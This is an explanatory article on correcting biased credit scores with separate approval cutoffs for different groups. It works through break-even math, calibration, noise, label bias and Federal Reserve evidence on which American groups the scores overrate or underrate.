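# Correcting a biased credit score with separate cutoffs for different groups

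## Credit scores, cutoffs and the ways a score can err between groups

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay what they borrow. Lenders in the United States use such scores to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what interest rate. Loan officers once judged applications by hand, but most national lenders had adopted some form of scoring by the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The best-known score today is the FICO score, named after the company that sells it. Its main rival is VantageScore, which the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) launched in 2006. Current versions of both generally run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means the borrower is more likely to repay.

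A credit score is calculated from a credit report, a file in which a bureau collects what lenders tell it about a person's accounts. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, payment history makes up about 35% of the score, amounts owed about 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. The score does not use income, race, sex, marital status or address. Some newer models use more than loan data. *Methodology Update* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York Fed's switch to VantageScore 4.0, which includes rent and utility payments and covers about 33 million people whom the previous score left out.

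A credit score predicts a fairly narrow outcome, usually whether a borrower will fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters (Albanesi and Vamossy 2024, *Credit Scores*). To build a scoring model, developers compare two snapshots of the same person's file taken 24 months apart, as FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains. They take the inputs from the earlier snapshot and use the later one to sort people into good and bad payers.

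A lender approves applicants whose scores meet a cutoff. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual for American bank examiners, describes managers weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans, and says a bank may keep several cutoffs, each tailored to a specific population. A score of 620 was a common cutoff for prime loans when *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used credit scores as its case study. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages, announced in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that from November 2025 its underwriting software would no longer require a minimum outside credit score. The software still applies a cutoff, but it is now a minimum risk threshold from Fannie Mae's own model.

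Lenders use an odds chart to turn a score, such as 650, into a probability that a loan will go bad. The chart shows how often loans to people at each score have gone bad in the past. According to the FDIC manual, these odds differ between banks and portfolios even where the score still ranks borrowers correctly by risk. They can differ between groups of people in the same way.

### The break-even chance

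Suppose a loan earns the lender a gain *G* if the borrower repays and costs it a loss *L* if the borrower defaults. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, the lender's average profit on the loan is

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

which equals zero when *p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*). That probability is the break-even chance. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use a loan that makes $300 or loses $700, so the break-even chance is 700/1,000, or 70%. A lender that wants the most profit approves everyone above the break-even chance and nobody below it.

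The same equation gives the relative cost of the lender's two mistakes. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the forgone gain, *G*, and approving someone who defaults costs *L*. The ratio *L*/*G* equals the break-even chance divided by one minus that chance. At a break-even chance of 82%, the ratio is 82/18, or about 4.6. If a good loan earns $18, a bad one loses $82, so one default cancels the gains on four or five good loans.

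The 82% figure comes from Hardt and colleagues, who used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003. At a score of 620, about 82% of people avoided default on all their accounts over the following 18 to 24 months, and Hardt and colleagues assume a lender for whom 620 is exactly the right cutoff. The figure is illustrative, since the chance of default on one particular new loan at that score was only about 2%, which would put the break-even chance near 98%. Real lenders also charge riskier borrowers more, so *G* varies from loan to loan. The logic of the cutoff still holds in both cases.

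### Measuring a score on two groups

A hypothetical lender has 400 applicants, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. Its odds chart lists a chance of repayment for each of three scores.

| Score | Stated chance | Group A applicants | Group A who would repay | Group B applicants | Group B who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| 650 | 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
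| 600 | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 110 | 77 (70%) |
| All | | 200 | 160 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |

The base rate, the share of a group that repays, is 80% in both groups. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, people with a given score repay at the rate predicted for that score. Here the chart's predicted rates are correct for group A but too low for group B at every score. A group B applicant with a score of 650 is as likely to repay as a group A applicant with a score of 700.

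If the lender relies on its chart and breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment, it approves only applicants who score 700. It then approves 90 of the 160 people in group A who would repay (56%) and 38 of the 160 in group B (24%). These percentages are the groups' true positive rates. It also approves 10 of the 40 people in group A who would default (25%) and 2 of the 40 in group B (5%). These are their false positive rates.

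Lowering the cutoff to 650 raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, to 81% and 50% in group A and to 52% and 17.5% in group B. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates repayers from defaulters, regardless of the cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly picked repayer has a higher score than a randomly picked defaulter, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

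In the example the AUC is 0.70 for group A and 0.68 for group B. The score sorts the two groups about equally well, yet a creditworthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a loan. (Real scores sort better than this three-step toy. Albanesi and Vamossy put the average AUC of a widely used score at about 0.85, and that of their own machine-learning model at about 0.91.)

### Four faults that go by the name of bias

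People who call a credit score biased may mean any of four faults. The score may be systematically too high or too low for one group, it may be noisier for one group, its developers may have trained it on records that are wrong more often for one group, or the outcomes of refused applicants may be missing.

The scores in the table rank people within group B correctly, but their level is shifted. No single cutoff suits both groups. At 650 the lender makes loans to people in group A who repay at 80%, which is below break-even, while at 700 it turns away people in group B who repay at 90%. The Federal Reserve found a similar pattern in American data, where scores rank risk correctly within every major group but repayment at a given score differs between groups. More recently, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 loans from one American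 online platform and concluded that its underwriting overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers tested calibration with a model they built from the same variables.

Noise is a separate problem, and checking calibration does not reveal it. Suppose group B's files held so little information that all 200 members got the same score, which gave each an 80% chance of repaying. The score would be perfectly calibrated, because 80% of them do repay, but its AUC would be only 0.5. A lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment to break even would refuse all of them, including the 160 who would repay. A lender could even produce this result on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a score stays calibrated when low-risk and high-risk people are lumped together and all given the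 average. It compares the tactic to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to minority neighborhoods.

In ordinary lending, this noise can arise without bad intent. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups, mainly because of the underlying credit reports, which list very few accounts for some people. Albanesi and Vamossy also found that scores perform worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Their own model predicted default more accurately for these borrowers using the same kind of report, so some of the noise seems to come from the scoring method.

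Biased records are harder to detect because lenders use those same records to check whether a score is accurate. The table shows true outcomes, meaning whether a person would repay on equal terms, but a lender has only the outcomes recorded in credit files. The two can differ because of recording mistakes. They can also differ because, according to "some observers" cited by the Federal Reserve, discrimination pushes people into costlier loans, the cost makes them fall behind, and the file then shows a default that fair terms might have prevented. Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that occurs at different rates in different groups.

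Suppose the files wrongly show a default for 18 of the 160 repayers in group B: 2 at a score of 700, 5 at 650 and 11 at 600. The recorded repayment rates for group B at those scores are then 90%, 80% and 60%, which exactly match the stated chances. The score passes any calibration test the lender can run on those records, but it still underrates group B as badly as before.

Experiments that deliberately corrupt training data suggest the damage can be large. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers relabeled some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad ones before training their models. This shifted the group's true positive rate markedly and affected overall fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group in the data did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a lending example in which most corrections applied after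 training met none of the group fairness criteria once the repayment labels were mismeasured.

The last fault comes from the cutoff. A lender has no repayment record for applicants it refuses. In the example, a lender that approves only at 700 sees 40 outcomes from group B and never learns that 45 of the 50 people at 650 would have repaid. It also cannot compute a true positive rate, because the denominator includes the people it wrongly refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes cases where a refused person's outcome exists but stays hidden from cases where there is no outcome because there was no loan to repay. The lender can still compute approval rates, since they do not depend on repayment.

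Bureau files fill part of the gap, because someone whom one lender refuses may borrow from another, but they fill it unevenly. FICO looked at people whose files held collections or adverse public records but no earlier credit account, and found that only 18.8% had a usable repayment record two years later. Those people had probably passed stricter checks to get credit, so their records are a poor guide to how the rest would have repaid. Developers often guess how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. The FDIC manual describes a typical development sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants whose outcomes the modeler has to infer.

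### Two aims for a correction

Someone correcting a credit score may want more accurate decisions, which means approving people whose chance of repaying is above the break-even level and refusing people below it. Or they may want to spread the remaining errors more evenly between groups. Public debate about biased scores often treats these goals as one, and sometimes a single change does serve both.

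Lowering group B's cutoff to 650 is such a case. It adds 50 people who repay at 90%. The lender gains $18 on a good loan and loses $82 on a bad one, so these loans bring in $400. The true positive rate in group B rises from 24% to 52%, close to group A's 56%. If the lender also lowered group A's cutoff to 650 to help creditworthy people in that group, their true positive rate would rise to 81%, but the extra loans would repay at only 80% and lose $100 in total. Accuracy would not be a reason to accept that loss, though there may be other good reasons.

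*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when a score is calibrated within groups, the cutoff that minimizes the cost of errors is the same for every group and depends only on the relative costs of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant. Separate cutoffs on such a score can still even out errors between groups, but they cannot make decisions more accurate. But the proof takes the outcome data as given. If the score matches biased records, the single cutoff is best for predicting those records but may be wrong for predicting who would repay.

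Evenness has several definitions. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, and equalized odds requires the same false positive rate as well. A score with none of the four faults will still usually leave some unevenness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered three properties: calibration within groups, the same average score for repayers in every group, and the same average score for defaulters in every group. They proved that a score can have all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

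In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantify the conflict for a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add, with suitable weights, the score's miscalibration between groups and the gaps between groups in average score among people with the same outcome. The total always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unequally the groups divide between repayers and defaulters. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while better prediction reduces the total. Because errors against a group can cancel errors in its favor, a total of zero does not prove that everyone was treated well.

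Lenders apply separate cutoffs to a score that someone else has already built. They can set a group's cutoff at any point in its ranking, but moving the cutoff doesn't reorder the people in the group or add information missing from their files. This limits which of the four faults separate cutoffs can repair, and for which of the two aims.

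## How separate cutoffs correct a score that is off by group

If a lender knows how often people in each group repay at each score, it can work out the most profitable cutoffs directly. Let *p_g*(*s*) be the chance that someone in group *g* with score *s* would repay, and let *b* be the break-even chance. The average profit on a loan to such a person then simplifies to

(*G* + *L*) × (*p_g*(*s*) − *b*)

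which is positive when *p_g*(*s*) is above *b* and negative when it is below. Each combination of group and score adds to total profit on its own, so the lender earns the most by approving every combination that reaches *b* and refusing the others. If *p_g*(*s*) rises with *s* in every group, the approved scores in a group form an unbroken range at the top. The rule then comes down to one cutoff per group, the lowest score at which that group's chance of repaying reaches *b*. In the TransUnion data, the profit-maximizing lender that Hardt and colleagues model does exactly this. It sets each racial group's cutoff at the score where 82% of that group avoid default.

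The rule works only if *p_g*(*s*) rises with *s*. If people in group B with a score of 640 repaid less often than those with 620, the best policy might be to approve at 620 and refuse at 640, which no cutoff can do.

### What the score has to get right

Let *r* be an applicant's chance of repaying given all the information in the application, not just the score and group. Then *p_g*(*s*) is the average of *r* among people in group *g* with score *s*. A lender using all the data would approve anyone whose *r* is at least the break-even chance *b*. Separate cutoffs reproduce those decisions only if, within each group, everyone whose *r* is at least *b* scores higher than everyone whose *r* is below *b*. For this to hold for every value of *b*, the score must rank everyone in each group in order of *r*.

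With separate cutoffs, a score only has to rank people correctly within each group. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* shows that any strictly increasing transformation of the true probability gives the best possible ranking. A score could therefore be wrong about the probability for every member of group B and still rank them perfectly. The distortion can also differ between groups, because each group's cutoff can be adjusted for it.

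Real scores rank applicants only roughly in the right order. Narasimhan and Agarwal, in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability*, give an upper bound on the extra cost this causes. Let *e* be the gap between the score's AUC and the highest AUC achievable with the same data, and let *q* be the base rate. With the best cutoff, the average cost per applicant exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most √(2*q*(1 − *q*)*e*), in units where the costs of the two mistakes add up to one. For a group with a base rate of 80% and an AUC 0.01 below the highest achievable, the bound is about 0.057, or about $5.70 per applicant with the running example's costs of $18 and $82. The bound is fairly loose, but it falls to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible.

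### Everyone in group B understated by 6 points

Suppose a score is an estimate of the chance of repayment, and the break-even chance is 82%. The score is accurate for group A but 6 percentage points too low for everyone in group B.

| Stated chance | True chance, group A | Average profit, group A | True chance, group B | Average profit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | −$12 | 76% | −$6 |
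| 0.76 | 76% | −$6 | 82% | $0 |
| 0.79 | 79% | −$3 | 85% | $3 |
| 0.82 | 82% | $0 | 88% | $6 |
| 0.85 | 85% | $3 | 91% | $9 |

A lender that trusts the score sets a single cutoff of 0.82. This cutoff is right for group A, but it requires a true chance of 0.88 from group B. The lender therefore refuses everyone in group B with a stated chance between 0.76 and 0.82, even though lending to them would be profitable. If each group has 100 applicants per percentage point of score, the lender refuses 600 such people. Loans to them would earn $3 each on average, so the lender forgoes $1,800.

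The best single cutoff is 0.79, halfway between the two groups' ideal cutoffs. It approves the previously rejected group B applicants who score above 0.79, but it also approves group A applicants whose true chance of repaying is only 79% to 82%. The total cost falls from $1,800 to $900, the lowest possible with one cutoff for both groups.

With a cutoff of 0.82 for group A and 0.76 for group B, the cost is zero, because the lender approves everyone whose true chance of repaying is at least 82% and nobody else. Separate cutoffs also correct for wrong rankings between members of different groups. Suppose an applicant from group A has a stated chance of 0.80 and one from group B has 0.78. The score ranks the group A applicant higher, although the group B applicant is more likely to repay (84% against 80%). Any single cutoff that approves the group B applicant must also approve the group A applicant.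 With separate cutoffs, the group A applicant is 2 points below the cutoff and the group B applicant is 2 points above it, the same distances as between their true chances and break-even.

The same method works when the lender has a fixed number of loans to give out. In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) look for cutoffs at which the last person approved in each group has the same chance of a good outcome, while total approvals stay constant. For this lender, those cutoffs are 0.85 for group A and 0.79 for group B, which both correspond to a true chance of 85%. The lender replaces 300 people in group A with 300 better risks in group B and earns $900 more.

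COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly clean real example outside credit of a steady shift between groups. A higher score means more risk. In data from Broward County, Florida, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* finds that women with a score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, and that this two-point difference persists across the range. A court that accounted for the difference could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. Wisconsin uses gender-specific risk assessment tools for this reason.

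The gain to a lender may be small even when the score is visibly off. In the case study by Hardt and colleagues, a single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the profit that the best separate cutoffs would earn. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) reports a similar result in medicine, where a risk model that ignored race was badly miscalibrated, yet adding race brought White patients a benefit worth only about $1.60 each, and Black and Hispanic patients almost nothing. The gains are small because most people get the same decision either way, and for those whose decision changes, the costs and benefits nearly balance. In the lending example, the newly approved loans earn $3 on average, compared with $18 for a loan that is sure to be repaid. That $3 counts only the lender's gain, though. More than four in five of the 600 refused applicants would have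 repaid, and they lose the whole loan when they are refused.

### Half of group B understated by 12 points

The average error is still 6 points if, at every score, the stated chance of repayment is 12 points too low for half of group B and correct for the other half. Overall, 82% of people in group B with a stated chance of 0.76 still repay. The best cutoff for group B is therefore still 0.76, and lowering it from 0.82 still brings in $1,800.

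The decisions are much worse than before, though. Among applicants with stated chances of 0.76 to 0.82, the 300 whose chances are understated have true chances of 88% to 94%, and loans to them earn $2,700. The other 300 have true chances of 76% to 82%, and loans to them lose $900. The lender also refuses 300 people with understated chances of 0.70 to 0.76. Their true chances are 82% to 88%, and loans to them would have earned $900. The separate cutoff therefore gains $1,800 over the single cutoff, half of the $3,600 the lender could have gained with full information.

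Moving group B's cutoff again doesn't help. Lowering it to 0.70 would bring in the $900 from the remaining good applicants, but it would also admit 300 people whose true chances are 70% to 76% and who would lose the lender $2,700. The list ranks some worse applicants above better ones. For example, someone with an accurate stated chance of 0.78 ranks above someone with a stated chance of 0.72 and a true chance of 84%. A cutoff only determines how far down the list the lender goes, so any cutoff that admits the better applicant also admits the worse one.

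A lender that compared repayment in group B with the score could not tell which of the two examples it was in, because the repayment rate at each score is the same in both. It would need another fact about applicants that distinguishes the two halves. It could then treat the halves as separate groups, with cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.82, and the correction would again be complete. Without such a fact, the score contains too little information about group B, and the problem is more one of noise than of level.

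### Recalibrating the score instead

The lender could approve exactly the same people by adding 6 points to the score of everyone in group B and keeping a single cutoff of 0.82, instead of lowering group B's cutoff by 6 points. In general, recalibrating by group means replacing each score *s* with *p_g*(*s*), the actual repayment rate of people in group *g* with that score. Because *p_g*(*s*) rises with *s*, the new score reaches *b* exactly when the old score reaches the group's cutoff.

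DiCiccio and colleagues use this equivalence to answer the worry that different cutoffs look unfair. They argue that the cutoffs differ only because the same score means different things in different groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the argument in reverse, that using a miscalibrated score is equivalent to using the wrong decision thresholds.

Setting a cutoff takes less information than recalibrating, because a lender only has to find the score at which a group's repayment rate crosses 82%, rather than the rate at every score. Recalibrating is worth the extra work if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates or credit limits, or if its break-even chance changes. In the 6-point example, the right gap between the cutoffs is 6 points whatever the break-even chance, but the size of the error in real scores may vary with the score. In the earlier three-score example,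 the lender's chart understated group B by 5 points at a score of 700 and by 10 points at 650.

A third route is to include group membership in the model itself, which, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), can typically correct miscalibrated risk scores. Coots and colleagues tried this with their reconstruction of an online platform's model. Once they added estimates of each borrower's race and gender, predicted default rates matched actual ones for every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, which suggests that the correction mostly shifted the level of predicted risk and did little to improve the ranking of borrowers. Approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and by half a point for men, and would rise by 1.5 points for women and 1 point for other racial groups. Correcting scores for accuracy can therefore lower a disadvantaged group's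 approvals as well as raise them. The researchers offer the figures only as an illustration, since American law does not allow a lender to use such a model.

### When the score is already calibrated

If a score is calibrated within groups, *p_g*(*s*) equals *s* in every group, so every group's chance of repaying reaches 82% at a score of 0.82. Separate cutoffs therefore cannot make decisions based on such a score more accurate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) adds that the best overall cutoff is also the best within each subgroup. Hardt and colleagues describe such a score as already including everything that group membership could reveal about repayment.

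If group B's stated chances were already right, lowering its cutoff would make decisions less accurate. With a cutoff of 0.76, the 600 extra borrowers would repay at 76% to 82% and the lender would lose $1,800 on them, as much as it gained from the same change when the score was 6 points too low. A lender might accept that loss for the sake of evenness between the groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that meeting common fairness criteria, such as equal false positive rates, with the smallest loss requires different cutoffs for different races.

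The result assumes that the break-even chance is the same for both groups. If defaults in one group cost the lender more, for example because it recovers less of the money, the cutoffs should differ even on a perfectly calibrated score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* lists other exceptions, such as when decision makers dislike risk and some groups' prospects are more uncertain than others'. The result also assumes that repayment records are unbiased.

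Calibration also does not make a score good. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites a proof from medical statistics that exact calibration guarantees a model does no clinical harm. In lending, calibration similarly guarantees that loans at every approved score at least break even on average. But if a lender recalibrated the scores in the 12-point example, they would be calibrated within groups too and would still mix good and bad risks.

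Lenders and regulators can easily mistake a gap in approved borrowers' overall repayment rates for miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly accurate score approves people in group A whose chances of repaying are 95% and 85%, in equal numbers, and people in group B whose chances are all 85%. Approved borrowers repay at 90% in group A and 85% in group B, although both groups faced the same cutoff. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that a single threshold generally produces such gaps even when the score equals the true probability. The relevant comparison for setting cutoffs is between people in each group who are right at the cutoff, whose repayment rates should be equal if the score is equally accurate for both groups.

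### Estimating the cutoffs from data

The examples assume that the lender knows *p_g*(*s*), but in practice it has to estimate the repayment rate from past borrowers in each group whose scores were close to the cutoff. When the true rate is 82%, an estimate based on 100 borrowers has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way (at 95% confidence), which is larger than the 6-point error it is meant to detect. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points takes about 2,500 borrowers. The typical development sample in the FDIC manual has 2,000 accounts with known outcomes for a whole portfolio, so a small group might contribute only a few dozen near the cutoff.

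Including borrowers whose scores are farther from the one in question gives a larger sample but biases the estimate, because those borrowers repay at different rates. DiCiccio and colleagues use a weighted average in which borrowers count for less the farther away their scores are, and they narrow the range of scores as the data grow. They also warn against treating several loans to one person as if they were loans to different people. In a simulation with 50,000 observations per group, they added 10,000 observations from just 10 people, and the estimated curve for one group changed drastically.

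A rough estimate is often good enough. The lender's loss from a misplaced cutoff grows with the square of the mistake, because a small mistake affects few people, all of them near break-even. In the 6-point example, any cutoff for group B between 0.70 and 0.82 is better than 0.82, so a lender that estimated the understatement at anywhere from just above 0 to just under 12 points would do better than with no correction. Narasimhan and Agarwal found something similar in experiments, where someone with a good ranking and only a small new sample does better to use the sample to choose a threshold than to train a new model.

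A group's overall repayment rate is not enough to determine its cutoff. Suppose group B repays 6 points more often than its scores predict. Tasche (2025) explains in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that there may be more than one way to adjust a set of probabilities to match a target rate. The scores could be 6 points too low for everyone in the group. Or they could be 12 points too low for half the group, all with scores far above the cutoff, and accurate near the cutoff. In the second case the right cutoff is still 0.82, and lowering it would lose money.

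Lowering a cutoff is harder to get right than raising one, because a lender has no repayment data of its own on people it used to refuse. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff temporarily to find out how those people repay, or moving it in steps and testing again after each one.

### Drift

A cutoff that was right when the lender set it can go wrong as the economy changes, even if the score still ranks people equally well. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested models on successive years of loans. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, but the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error moved from year to year. That threshold is not the same as a lender's break-even point, so the result only suggests that lenders' cutoffs would need to move too. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*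 (2026) found calibration errors of 7 to 8 points when it applied models to a later period. Recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the error, but it used outcomes from that later period, which a lender doesn't have when it makes the loans. If the lender waits two years to see who repays, its cutoffs will be based on the borrowers of two years ago.

If drift affects all groups alike, the lender has to move every cutoff but can leave the gap between them alone. After the start of the pandemic, delinquency on car loans and credit cards first fell and then, from 2021, rose for borrowers across the range of scores (Federal Reserve, 2024). Other changes affected some borrowers more than others. The scores of homeowners who paused their mortgage payments rose by 14 points on average, against 7 for other borrowers, because their credit reports listed them as if they were still paying, according to Insurance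 Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). The federal government also marked past-due student loans as current. In 2025, researchers writing on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, estimated that the scores of more than nine million student borrowers would drop significantly once delinquencies appeared on their reports again. A group with many student borrowers may well have needed a different cutoff once that happened.

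### Groups within groups

The audit by Coots and colleagues suggests that real groups, like the one in the 12-point example, can contain two kinds of people whom the score treats differently. They found errors in opposite directions for Black borrowers and for women, and Black women are subject to both. Within each racial group, loans to men earned less than loans to women. A lender that set cutoffs by race alone would require the same score from Black men and Black women, although the platform's returns on loans to the two differed.

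The obvious remedy is to use finer groups. Much research pursues multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated in a large collection of overlapping subgroups. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* places multicalibration between ordinary calibration and a much stricter standard, which requires the score to be right for every combination of characteristics. The amount of data limits how much finer groups can help. If a lender divides 2,500 group B borrowers near its cutoff into ten equal subgroups, the margin of error grows from 1.5 points for the whole set to nearly 5 for each subgroup.

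## Which groups American credit scores overrate and underrate

A correction for accuracy raises a group's cutoff if the score overrates that group and lowers it if the score underrates them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) has the most detailed public evidence on which American groups are overrated or underrated. In its data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than other people with the same score, and recent immigrants less often.

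### How the Federal Reserve measured the error

Congress ordered the study in a 2003 law. Earlier researchers had lacked the data because credit files do not list race, and federal law generally bars lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. The Board used a nationally representative sample of 301,536 anonymous TransUnion files from June 2003, which Hardt and colleagues later used too. The Social Security Administration supplied race or ethnicity, sex, age and national origin, and a commercial data company supplied marital status. TransUnion updated the files in December 2004 so the Board's staff could see who had fallen behind on payments over those 18 months.

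The files came with two commercial scores, TransUnion's TransRisk score and VantageScore. Because both formulas are secret, the staff also built their own score by imitating industry practice. They chose the 19 facts that best predicted default from 312 in each file, and used separate formulas for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious blemishes on their records. They then converted all three scores to ranks on a scale up to 100, with 50 as the median.

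To measure the error, Federal Reserve Board staff used the default rate of everyone with a given score as the predicted rate for that score. They subtracted it from the default rate of, say, married people with that score, and averaged the differences over all scores. A positive result means the score overrates the group. The method compares each group with the whole population, so a score that overrates some people must underrate others.

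The staff repeated the comparison with five definitions of default. The broadest counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account, old or new, or who acquired a collection account or an adverse public record. By that definition, 28% of people defaulted. The narrowest counted only loans opened in the six months after the first snapshot, and 3.4% of those defaulted. The narrowest definition is closer to what a lender wants to know about a new applicant. TransRisk gives the cleanest test of the three scores because TransUnion had developed it before June 2003. The developers of the other two had fitted them to data from roughly the same months that the study used to check them.

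### Who defaulted more or less than predicted

Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less, whichever score the staff used, as separate cutoffs require.

For all three scores and all five definitions of default, Black people, single people and residents of low-income or mostly minority neighborhoods defaulted more often than their scores predicted. Asian, married and foreign-born people and residents of high-income neighborhoods defaulted less often than predicted. Hispanic people, whose average score was also low, were in neither group.

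Some of the errors were large. By the broadest definition of default, 65.9% of Black people defaulted, compared with 60.3% predicted from their TransRisk scores. On new accounts, the actual rate was 21.7% and the predicted rate was 18.3%. Recent immigrants defaulted less often than predicted. This group was defined as people aged 30 or over who had applied for a Social Security card in the previous ten years. Their default rate was 5% below the prediction by the broadest definition and more than 25% below it on newly opened loans.

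The results for young people depended on the score. TransRisk overrated people under 30 by about 1.5 percentage points on the broadest definition of default, but VantageScore underrated them on some definitions. Federal Reserve Board staff traced the disagreement to what each score was meant to predict. VantageScore predicts default on one randomly chosen account, which tends to lower the scores of people with few accounts, many of whom are young. Its predictions for young people were about right on that definition. Different definitions of default could therefore lead a lender to opposite conclusions about a group's cutoff.

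The result for Black borrowers was more robust. Leaving out unpaid medical and utility bills, which lenders and collectors report inconsistently, reduced the error by only about 0.1 point. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status, neighborhood and a rough estimate of income reduced the error from 5.6 points to 4.7.

### What equal-risk cutoffs would do

To make the last person approved in every group equally risky, a lender would set a higher cutoff for Black applicants and a lower one for recent immigrants. The lender in the running example breaks even when 18% of borrowers default, so its cutoff is a stated repayment chance of 82%. Black borrowers defaulted on new accounts about 19% more often than predicted. If that proportion held at every score, the lender would have to raise their cutoff to 85%, which is a predicted default rate of about 15%. Recent immigrants' new loans went bad at least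 a quarter less often than predicted, so the lender could lower their cutoff to 76%, a predicted default rate of 24%. With the 5% error from the broadest definition, though, their cutoff would fall only to 81%.

These figures are rough because the published errors are averages over all scores. More than half of Black people in the sample were in the lowest fifth of TransRisk scores, where prime lenders rarely lend, so their average error mostly describes people far below a typical cutoff.

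Correcting the score only for accuracy would reduce Black applicants' access to credit, because it would raise their cutoff. Their average score was 25.6, against 54.0 for white people, so a single cutoff for everyone already refuses a far larger share of them. A higher cutoff would refuse more, including many who would have repaid, and the lender would gain little, judging by Hardt and colleagues' case study with the same data. The same correction would approve more recent immigrants.

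### Changing the model's weights

A lender or score developer might prefer to fix the model and keep one cutoff. This could work if the error came from proxies, which are inputs that predict default partly because they indicate race or age. Critics had suspected, for example, that loans from finance companies count against borrowers partly because Black borrowers use them more.

Federal Reserve Board staff tested this on the model they had built. They kept its 19 inputs but re-estimated the weights in two ways that kept differences between races from influencing them. One version used only white people's files. The other used everyone's files and estimated a separate constant for each racial group, which absorbed any general difference in default between groups. The staff left those constants out when they calculated the scores. They did the same for age, using only people aged 40 or over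 in one version and everyone in the other, with constants for age in both.

The table shows how average scores changed, in points on the 100-point scale. It also includes a cruder remedy, dropping the average age of a person's accounts from the formula for people with clean records.

| Change to the model | Group | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral weights | Black people | +0.1 |
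| Race-neutral weights | Recent immigrants | +0.3 |
| Age-neutral weights | Under 30 | −0.4 |
| Age-neutral weights | 62 and over | +1.5 |
| Age-neutral weights | Recent immigrants | −0.7 |
| Account age dropped | Under 30 with clean records | +5.4 |
| Account age dropped | Recent immigrants with clean records | +6.7 |

Race-neutral weights changed almost nothing. Only about 2% of people's scores moved by 5 points or more, the weight on finance-company loans stayed virtually the same, and the model overrated Black borrowers by as much as before. The inputs were evidently not proxies for race. This method also could not have removed the error, because it estimates the difference in default between races and then leaves that difference out of the score. Separate cutoffs account for the difference when the decision is made.

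Age-neutral weights made a small difference. The ordinary model had given account age too little weight, which is surprising because older people have older accounts and default less, so the model might be expected to give it too much. The age-neutral weights penalize short histories more heavily, which lowered the scores of recent immigrants even though those scores were already too low.

Recent immigrants' scores are low because their American credit files are short. People arrive in the United States with a blank credit file whatever their age, and American bureaus generally cannot see their foreign records (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025, *Immigration and Credit in America*). A 40-year-old who recently arrived can therefore have a file like a 22-year-old's. According to the Federal Reserve Board, recent immigrants had credit profiles like young people's but repaid like others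 of their own age. The length of their credit history lowered their scores by 12.4 points relative to those of people born in the country, and their better payment records offset only about half of that.

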